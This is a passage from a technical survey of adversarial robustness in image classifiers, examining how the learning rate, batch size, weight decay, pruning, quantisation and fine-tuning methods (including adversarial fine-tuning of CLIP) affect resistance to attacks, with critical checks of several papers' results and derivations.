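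Using smaller images saves more computation than using fewer attack steps. When Wang and colleagues shrank the images in their long first stage from 224 to 112 pixels on each side, computation fell by 75%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation, because it can train on more images. The smaller network then needs less computation to classify each image, which helps people who expect to use it heavily. Adversarial training doesn't increase the computation needed for classification.

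## Learning rate, weight decay, batch size and compression

Networks trained without adversarial examples also differ in robustness, partly because of settings that people choose for clean accuracy or speed. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay influence how sharply the loss curves around the trained network, and compression changes the network further. These effects are mostly smaller than that of adversarial training, and a setting that makes one kind of attack harder can make another easier.

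### From the learning rate to the sharpness of the solution

The sharpness of a trained network is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. It measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Researchers call a solution with low sharpness a flat minimum.

The learning rate limits how sharp a solution can be. Suppose that a model has one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $s\theta^2/2$, so its sharpness is $s$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

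$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta s\theta=(1-\eta s)\,\theta ,$$

which approaches the minimum only if $s<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 25, each step would multiply $\theta$ by −1.5, and training would move further away. A learning rate of 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in much sharper places.

This link is proved for a quadratic loss, but the evidence for it in real networks comes mainly from measurement. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked sharpness in networks trained using the whole training set for each update, and found that training became unstable when sharpness crossed $2/\eta$. *Self-Stabilization* (2022), which gives a theoretical account of this behaviour, describes sharpness as rising during training until it reaches that limit.

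Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, proved a related result for a network with one output that fits every training example exactly under a squared-error loss. Let $a_{ij}$ be the derivative of the output for example $i$ with respect to parameter $j$, $n$ the number of examples and $B$ the batch size. If SGD is stable at this solution, in a sense that they define separately for each power, then

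$$\frac1n\sum_i a_{ij}^2\le\frac2\eta,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i a_{ij}^4\le\frac{4B}{\eta^2}.$$

A higher learning rate tightens both limits. A smaller batch tightens only the second limit, which mainly restricts unusually large derivatives. The limits apply to each parameter separately, so summing them over millions of parameters gives a bound far too loose to predict the sharpness of a real network.

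### From the weights to the input

Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input. Ma and Ying connect the two through the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $u$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the product $Wx$. Then

$$\nabla_W f=u\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_x f=W^\top u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla_x f\|_2\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_2 ,$$

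where $\|W\|_2$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. In a network that Ma and Ying trained on Fashion-MNIST, this norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off. For an image vector of length 10, the input gradient could be at most 0.227 times as long as the weight gradient.

The proved inequality implies that a flat solution has short input gradients at the training images if the ratio of norms is moderate, but it allows a sharp solution to have short ones too. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) adds that the ratio varies too much between experiments for the bound alone to explain why sharpness and input gradients rise together. Ma and Ying observed this relationship empirically, measuring a strong correlation between the lengths of the two gradients in the Fashion-MNIST network and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. High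 learning rates and small batches gave low values of both.

Sharpness can also change while the network's outputs stay the same. For example, multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 changes the curvature with respect to the weights but not the outputs. Ma and Ying say that SGD does not usually reach such unbalanced networks.

### Does a flat solution resist attacks?

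One way to test this is to reduce sharpness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to the weights, and it trains on unaltered images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, compared it with ordinary and adversarial training, using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 32/255:

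| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Unlike adversarial training, SAM improved both figures over ordinary training. But the perturbation budget was only a quarter of the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and SAM's robust accuracy was still less than half that of the adversarially trained networks.

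Tsipras and colleagues proposed a model with one strong, robust feature and many weak ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that SAM puts more relative weight on the robust feature in this model. This result explains the direction of SAM's effect but little of its size. If the weak features have a mean of 0.03, adversarial training with a budget of 0.015 doubles the relative weight of the robust feature, while SAM with a weight change of 0.1 raises it by only about 0.7%.

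In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) linked robustness to another kind of flatness. They found that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had flatter minima of the loss on attacked images. However, in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) proved that flatness guarantees robustness only close to an input. They found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. A network can therefore be flat at both an image and an adversarial version of it, with a decision boundary in between.

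### Four settings and two kinds of attack

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured how four settings affect robustness to transfer attacks and query attacks. They changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.4 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.99 |
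| Batch size | 128 | 32 to 2,048 |

With momentum, each update includes a share of the previous one. If the gradient stays the same, a momentum of 0.9 eventually makes the steps ten times as long, and 0.99 makes them a hundred times as long.

Most experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each result. Zimmer and Karame tested single networks and groups of three, five or seven networks whose scores they averaged. In an ordinary ensemble, each network had a different random start and trained on all the data. In a distributed model, each network trained on a separate part of the data, with the classes spread either evenly or unevenly among the parts.

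Both attacks used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and were run on 1,000 test images. The transfer attack used ten substitute models of various architectures, all trained with the default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows. The table shows the results for a single network and for a distributed model of three networks with evenly spread classes.

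| Learning rate | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: query | Distributed: clean | Distributed: transfer | Distributed: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Zimmer and Karame report that lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and that raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. These figures are percentage points of robust accuracy, and both match the distributed model's results in the table. Its robust accuracy against transfer attacks rose from 2% to 66% as the learning rate fell from 0.4 to 0.001. Its robust accuracy against query attacks rose from 20% to 48% as the learning rate increased from 0.0001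 to 0.1, which is already the default. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points over that range, so some of the gain in query robustness comes from a better classifier.

The benefit of averaging more networks depended on the attack and on how the networks were trained. With a learning rate of 0.0001, an ordinary ensemble of seven had 28% accuracy under the query attack, compared with 13% for one network, but its 52% accuracy under the transfer attack was only slightly better than the single network's. For distributed models with evenly spread classes and the default learning rate, going from three networks to seven raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 7% to 63%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%, because each network had less data.

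On ImageNet, Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21% but reduced accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 23%. Both changes were in the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but the gain under the transfer attack was much smaller, and clean accuracy fell by 13 points. In a distributed model on CIFAR-10 that used MobileNetV2, a small architecture, robustness to the query attack peaked at a learning rate of 0.02 and was lower at 0.1, so a higher learning rate does not always improve query robustness.

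The other settings mattered most in distributed models. Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000001 raised the three-network model's accuracy under the transfer attack from 6% to 64% but lowered its accuracy under the query attack from 46% to 35%. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 2,048 had a similar effect, raising accuracy under the transfer attack from 1% to 66% and lowering it under the query attack from 48% to 34%. Each change also lowered clean accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

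Zimmer and Karame also conclude that lower momentum improves query robustness. This doesn't fit their explanation, since lower momentum shortens the steps much as a lower learning rate does. In a single network, query robustness stayed at 28% or 29% for every momentum up to 0.95. It dropped to 17% at 0.99, probably because training worked badly there, as clean accuracy also fell to 84%.

Small differences in query robustness are unreliable in this study. The same network, with all four settings at their defaults, appears in each of the four comparisons, and its accuracy under the query attack is 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Accuracy falls to 13% at the lowest learning rate, well below that range, but the 6-point difference between 20% at a learning rate of 0.001 and 26% at 0.1 is smaller than the 8-point spread for the default network.

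### Why the two attacks respond in opposite ways

A transfer attack works if the direction that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target's. To a first approximation, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\|_2\,\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' input gradients. Zimmer and Karame measured this cosine, which they call gradient similarity, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a substitute trained with a learning rate of 0.1. For targets with high learning rates the median was about 0.25. It approached zero as the learning rate fell, which means that the substitute's gradient no longer indicated how to attack the target.

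A query attack searches on the target itself, so a mismatch with other models offers no protection. What matters is how far the attacker must move the input, and smoothness affects this distance. Let $c$ be the increase in loss needed to change the answer, $g$ the input gradient and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Zimmer and Karame cite a bound from 2019:

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{c}{\|g\|_2}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|_2^3}.$$

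With $c=1$ and a gradient length of 4, the guaranteed distance is 0.22 if the curvature is 1 and 0.125 if the curvature is 4. Zimmer and Karame measured the input curvature on 100 images and found that it increased as the learning rate fell. This relationship is only empirical, since Ma and Ying's proof bounds the input gradient and not the curvature.

For transfer attacks, Zimmer and Karame claim a proof that a less smooth target lowers an upper limit on the probability of success. The target's part of that limit is

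$$\frac{\xi}{\ell-\varepsilon b\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\sigma\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell$ the smallest loss for any wrong label, $b$ the greatest gradient length and $S$ the highest gradient similarity. Lower similarity does reduce this expression. But higher curvature shrinks the denominator and so increases it, which is the opposite of the claim. The limit falls only if the loss of similarity outweighs the extra curvature, and the formula does not establish that it does. The measured drop in similarity is therefore the better explanation.

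All ten substitute models were trained at the default learning rate, so the targets trained at low learning rates resembled them least. An attacker who suspects that a target was trained at a low rate could train substitutes at a low rate too, and their gradients might match the target's better. Zimmer and Karame's main experiments do not include this adaptive attack.

### A joint search for settings

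Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that make a model resist both attacks. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, and tried 100 combinations for each kind of model. The search maximised clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. The table compares the chosen settings with an adversarially trained network.

| Model | Clean | Transfer | Query |
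|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Ensemble of seven | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Distributed, five networks, even classes | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Distributed, three networks, uneven classes | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Adversarial training was more robust to both attacks in every comparison, by 21 points on average, but its clean accuracy was one to four points lower. Its disadvantage is the computation it needs, up to 40 GPU hours per model according to Zimmer and Karame. The tuned settings needed 41 passes through the data on average, compared with 186 for the defaults. Under the transfer attack, tuning was 16 points better than JPEG compression of the input images for the single network, but 5 points worse for the three-network distributed model.

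The reported gains from tuning, up to 43 points for transfer attacks and 10 for query attacks, are relative to the average of all the earlier settings, including poor ones. Compared with the default settings, the three-network model with uneven classes gained about 30 points under the transfer attack and 5 under the query attack, with no change in clean accuracy.

For the single network, the search chose a learning rate of 0.129, slightly above the default, but combined it with a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay about 24 times smaller than usual. In all four cases, the product of learning rate and weight decay was 3 to 370 times smaller than with the defaults. The settings evidently act together, so a rule for the learning rate alone could mislead.

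These results concern black-box attackers and do not establish white-box robustness. An attacker who has the target's parameters can follow the target's gradient directly, even if it barely resembles a substitute model's. If lower learning rates do make the network less smooth, they should make this attack easier.

### Pruning and low-rank structure

People compress networks to save memory and computation. Pruning sets weights to zero, either one by one (unstructured) or in whole neurons or filters (structured). Low-rank approximation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a network to suit structured pruning or low-rank approximation can itself make the network vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

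Their argument concerns how evenly a matrix's singular values are distributed. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions, and the square root of the sum of their squares is its Frobenius norm. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 10. If all the values are equal, each is 1, and no perturbation grows. If four values are 5 and the rest are zero, the matrix takes far less memory to store, but a perturbation along one of the four corresponding directions becomes five times as long. Random noise grows no more on average than in the first case, because most of it lies in directions that the matrix maps to zero.

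For a matrix with $h$ singular values, of which the largest $k$ hold nearly all of the total, Barsbey and colleagues proved that

$$\|W\|_2\le\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of the total outside the top $k$, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the top values are. In the example, the limit is exactly 1 for the even matrix and 25 for the concentrated one, whose true value is 5. The formula therefore gives the right trend but can exaggerate it. A similar result applies to neurons. If a few neurons hold most of a layer's weight, an L-infinity attacker can change their outputs greatly.

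Barsbey and colleagues tested the mechanism on an MNIST network with one hidden layer. They penalised the sum of the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed, so that only the concentration of the singular values changed. As concentration increased, robust accuracy fell sharply, and the attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions. The same decline appeared in several convolutional networks and vision transformers and persisted under adversarial training. Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas larger weights without concentration made them vulnerable only to perturbations computed for each image.

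Pruning can also remove sensitive directions. In the earlier linear example, 3,072 weights of ±0.01 gave an image a score of 0.6, and a perturbation within the 8/255 budget could shift that score by up to 0.96. If the contributions of half the weights cancel out for this image, deleting those weights leaves the score at 0.6 but reduces the largest shift to 0.48, so the attack fails. If the deleted weights had supplied half of the score, it would fall to 0.3, and the attack would still succeed.

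This helps explain why studies of pruning disagree. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites work in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed had higher robust accuracy than the originals. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also found that networks with unstructured pruning were more robust, with the largest advantage at medium attack strengths. It offers the hypothesis that this method removes weights tied to sensitive directions. Barsbey and colleagues cite a finding that moderate sparsity helps but extreme sparsity makes a network fragile again.

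*S2AP* (2025) prunes a network while reducing the sharpness of the loss with respect to the scores used to choose which weights to keep. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points when 80% to 95% of the weights were removed. With 99% removed, it lowered robust accuracy from 32.66% to 31.09% and clean accuracy from 66.19% to 60.27%.

Barsbey and colleagues pruned an ordinary adversarially trained network and one that had also been trained for compressibility. The compressible network never matched the ordinary one's unpruned accuracy, but it kept its clean and robust accuracy much better as they removed more filters. Which network is better therefore depends on how much it will be compressed. The results improved when they pruned each layer according to how much of its weight would be lost, and when they penalised unequal sizes among the largest filters.

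### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights, activations or both with fewer bits by rounding each number to one of a few levels. Rounding can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. With 2 bits, an activation between 0 and 1 has four possible levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attacker raises an activation from 0.40 to 0.45, both values round to 1/3, and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it from 0.49 to 0.51, the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, a change about 17 times as large as the attacker's.

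*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that models quantised to 2 or 4 bits kept higher accuracy than 32-bit models under small pixel perturbations, but lost accuracy more steeply as the attack grew stronger. Low precision gave little protection against adversarial patches. Patches computed on a 32-bit model still worked on its 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions, so an attacker may not need access to the compressed model.

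*Breaking TinyML* (2026), which studies quantised models on very small devices, cites an evaluation in which 8-bit models resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. The evaluation used only query-based attacks, taken unchanged from work on ordinary networks. An attack designed for the quantised model and its hardware might work better, especially because rounding can mask gradients.

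### Testing the compressed model

A compressed network can keep its clean accuracy while its decision boundary moves closer to the data. For example, when Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned networks after pruning, a common way to recover lost accuracy, robust accuracy deteriorated much faster than clean accuracy, so checking only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

Anyone who compresses a network needs to recompute the attacks on the final version, because its most sensitive directions may differ from the original's. They also need to prove any robustness certificate again, since a bound on the original weights does not cover the rounded or pruned ones.

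## Fine-tuning pre-trained image models

Fine-tuning can reduce robust accuracy even in unpruned networks. People often build an image classifier by fine-tuning a network that someone else trained on millions of images, and they usually aim only for clean accuracy. The robustness of the result depends partly on the starting network and partly on which parameters they change and when they stop training.

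### What each method changes

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Linear probing updates only the last layer, which computes the class scores, so the features stay exactly as pre-training left them. Parameter-efficient methods usually keep the pre-trained weights $W_0$ fixed and learn a small correction $\Delta W$, so that a layer computes

$$W_0x+\Delta W\,x .$$

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) builds the correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. In a base-size vision transformer, an attention matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. Two thin matrices of rank 8 together have 12,288 entries, about 2% as many. BitFit changes only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output.

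Adapters are small extra networks inserted between existing layers. Each one compresses the activations, applies a nonlinear function and expands them again. Compacter shrinks the adapters by building their matrices from Kronecker products. The Kronecker product of two matrices replaces every entry of the first with a copy of the second, multiplied by that entry. A 4 by 4 matrix and a 192 by 24 matrix, with 4,624 entries in all, can therefore define a 768 by 96 matrix with 73,728 entries. Another method, (IA)³, multiplies activations by learned factors.

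### Robust accuracy rises and then falls

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, applied these seven methods to a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million ImageNet photographs. They produced 231 models and used five datasets for the adversarial tests: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (objects), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). They ran a PGD attack with 15 steps and a budget of 1/255 throughout training, at first after every 50 updates, to see when robustness changed.

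On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy peaked near 25% at around update 400 and then fell to about 10%. The early rise is unsurprising, because the new parameters start with random values and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Because of the later fall, training until clean accuracy is highest produces a much less robust model than stopping near update 400.

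Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts its general features to the new classes and then learns fragile patterns in the new images. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. They also report the rise and fall for linear probing, which cannot learn new features. The fall there must come from the last layer giving more weight to fragile features the network already had.

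The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy was mild on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy stayed fairly stable as clean accuracy rose its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last ten points of clean accuracy gains. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer details a network needs to separate many similar classes.

### Which methods did best

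To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy at each stage of training. They kept the stages that no other stage beat on both measures and calculated the area under the curve through them. A larger area means a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

| Dataset | BitFit | Adapters | LoRA | Compacter | (IA)³ | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
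| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| CUB-200 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the two simpler datasets and Compacter on the three harder ones. Full fine-tuning was below average on every dataset. According to the paper's table, Compacter beat the average by 24% on Caltech-256 and by 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, but the text swaps the two percentages.

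Compacter beat BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the harder datasets, so BitFit did well throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that methods that change the network in or around its attention layers work better on hard tasks. LoRA and adapters also do this, but both scored below full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, so the location of the changes doesn't explain the ranking.

The area cannot exceed the highest clean accuracy multiplied by the highest robust accuracy. When clean accuracy is near 90%, the area therefore mostly reflects the best robust accuracy at any stage of training. Someone could get that accuracy by stopping at the right moment, but training to the end may give a very different result.

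The perturbation budget of 1/255 is also only an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the study compares models that are all weakly robust. The conference version of *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* argues that PGD alone is enough because it is reliable for undefended models. That is reasonable for the large decline on Caltech-256, but a second attack could easily reverse a lead of 0.01.

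Robustness to natural changes, by contrast, levelled off without later collapsing. Li and colleagues measured it by training on one style of image, such as photographs, and testing on others, such as sketches. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on the other styles, at about 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at about 61%.

### A check of the linear model

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that updating more parameters makes a classifier more fragile. They start from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with $d$ weak features of mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The pre-trained classifier gives each weak feature a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. The score multiplied by the label then has mean $\eta(d+k)/d$. They give its variance as $(d+k)/d^2$, so an accuracy of 99% requires

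$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}} .$$

If fine-tuning updates all the weights, the limit falls from $2.33/\sqrt d$ to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. The paper concludes that full fine-tuning lets the classifier rely on features that are each weaker and so easier to reverse.

The variance would be correct if the original weights and the added weights applied to different features. But they share $k$ features, each of which now has a weight of $2/d$ and contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance. The correct variance and limit are

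$$\frac{d-k}{d^2}+\frac{4k}{d^2}=\frac{d+3k}{d^2},\qquad \eta\ge\frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k} .$$

With $d=10{,}000$, the limit is 0.0233 without fine-tuning. It is also 0.0233 with full fine-tuning ($k=d$), not 0.0165 as claimed, because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, which doubles the score without changing its sign. For values of $k$ in between, the limit is higher by at most 6%. The model therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more fragile. The error does not affect the measurements, which do not depend on this calculation.

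### A second evaluation

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, all convolutional networks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They attacked the fine-tuned models with the gradient-sign method, PGD and random noise at perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They conclude that robustness varies with the dataset, which agrees with Li and colleagues. But they did not compare fine-tuning methods or track robustness during training, so their results cannot show whether it rises and then falls.

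Their figures also suggest that the tests were flawed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, which should reduce a ten-class model's accuracy to about 10%. Yet the lowest accuracy they report for MobileNetV2 on MNIST under PGD is 69.62%, while the weaker one-step attack reduced it to 10.22%. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns among their warning signs.

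The noise results are odd too. ResNet50 classified 92.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but at most 51.15% of noisy ones, even though the smallest noise budget was only about a quarter of one intensity step. The figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing among the three architectures.

### When robustness from pre-training survives

Linear probing can preserve robustness because it leaves the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, unchanged. Suppose that the encoder turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, and that no allowed perturbation moves this vector by more than $r$. If the new last layer has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class and assigns $x$ to class $c$, its answer cannot change as long as

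$$f(x)_c-f(x)_j>r\,\|w_c-w_j\|_2\quad\text{for every other class } j .$$

For example, if the scores differ by 2 and the weight vectors are 4 apart, the prediction stays the same for any $r$ below 0.5. Robustness can still disappear if the new task depends on details that the encoder barely represents, because the last layer then needs large weights to separate the classes. Full fine-tuning can also reduce robustness by increasing $r$.

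*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) supports the first part of this account. It compares ResNet-based models pre-trained on ImageNet with and without labels, and finds that robustness on ImageNet correlates strongly with robustness after linear probing on other datasets. The correlation shows that differences in robustness between models persist after transfer, but it doesn't show that any of the models is robust enough to use.

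A pre-trained encoder's weaknesses can also survive fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers an attacker who downloads a public encoder and computes adversarial examples on it. These examples can fool classifiers that other people have built from the encoder, even after fine-tuning.

If the original network is not robust, a developer can use adversarial training during fine-tuning, but this often works poorly. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) finds that training with even a small perturbation budget can leave clean accuracy far below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes close to random guessing. The attacks delay the network's adaptation to the new task until late in training. To remedy this, the paper proposes varying the budget during training.

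Models tuned with few trainable parameters still need careful testing. Eskandar, Imtiaz and Wang (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, studied prompt tuning, which learns a few extra input vectors for the transformer. They found that earlier defences masked gradients when applied to prompt tuning and failed against adaptive attacks. Their version of adversarial training updates only about 1% of the parameters.

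Ideally, adversarial training would happen only once, before anyone adapts the model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, after adversarial pre-training, a linear transformer can learn a new task from clean examples in its input, without changing its parameters, and approach the best possible robust accuracy. The proof applies to a simplified case, in which the data are drawn from normal distributions and are much simpler than photographs.

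### Choosing which layer to change

Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on clean images could recover some of its lost clean accuracy, if the robustness survived. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for a layer that can change safely. They define the robust criticality of layer $i$ as

$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2\le0.1\|\theta_i\|_2}R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta),$$

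where $R$ is the average loss on attacked images and $\Delta\theta_i$ changes only that layer's weights. This is a measure of sharpness for one layer. To save computation, they attack the images once, hold the perturbed images fixed and search for the most damaging change to the weights.

In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second stage raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to one layer in the last stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, almost to zero.

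Their method, RiFT, then works as follows:

1. Select the least critical layer.
2. Train only that layer on clean images for ten passes, which turns the original weights $\theta_{AT}$ into $\theta_{FT}$.
3. Blend the two sets of weights as $(1-\alpha)\theta_{AT}+\alpha\theta_{FT}$, and choose the $\alpha$ with the highest clean accuracy among those that cost at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

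For this ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur rose from 73.56% to 75.69%. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255 stayed at about 53.6%. Across three architectures, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, it rose by only about 0.3 points on each CIFAR dataset.

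The third step ensures that robust accuracy hardly falls, so a more informative test is whether other layers would have done as well:

| Layers trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last only | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 53.65% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same in every case, but robust accuracy was about one point higher when the least critical layer was chosen. The other three results break the 0.1-point rule, so Zhu and colleagues evidently selected them differently. However, they also tried different blends for each choice and report that only the least critical layer preserved robustness.

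Ordinary fine-tuning is much less harmful than the criticality score suggests. In the worst case, changing the most critical layer could have lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, but training it on clean images lowered it by just over one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a layer's criticality limits how much robust loss can rise, but only if the layer's weights change by no more than 10%. RiFT does not enforce that limit, and holding the perturbed images fixed can underestimate criticality, so the proof doesn't guarantee RiFT's results. They also used test accuracy to choose which versions of the weights to keep, which may inflate gains of one or two points.

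### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP uses separate encoders to turn images and text into vectors, and labels a photograph with the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. It can do this for classes it was not trained to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Many larger systems reuse CLIP's image encoder, so a robust replacement could protect them, provided its vectors still match the original text vectors.

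*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) distinguishes two ways of making the image encoder robust. TeCoA, the earlier method, trains it to match attacked images with the correct class names, which can lead to overfitting. FARE needs no labels. It trains a new encoder $\phi$ to give each attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean image:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

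*Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar objective to make the encoder easier to interpret. Let $g$ be the gradient of the similarity between an image and a caption, taken with respect to the image. To a first approximation, an L-infinity attacker can change that similarity by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so training against the attack penalises the sum of the absolute gradient values. This favours gradients with a few large values over those with many small ones, and the resulting maps look less noisy. The paper uses a smoothed form of this penalty and averages over noisy copies of each image.

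Researchers fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer for two passes over ImageNet, with an adversarial perturbation budget of 4/255. The share of gradient maps whose highest point fell on the correct object rose from 25.77% to 71.15%. The share rose from 51.00% to 73.98% for Grad-CAM, but only from 86.61% to 87.40% for Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP. When they added a trained linear classifier, gradient maps still improved greatly, while Grad-CAM stayed at about 33%.

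Gong and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy fell faster when the scores came from the fine-tuned encoder, so its maps more accurately marked the pixels that carry information about the label. The test doesn't show which pixels CLIP itself relied on.

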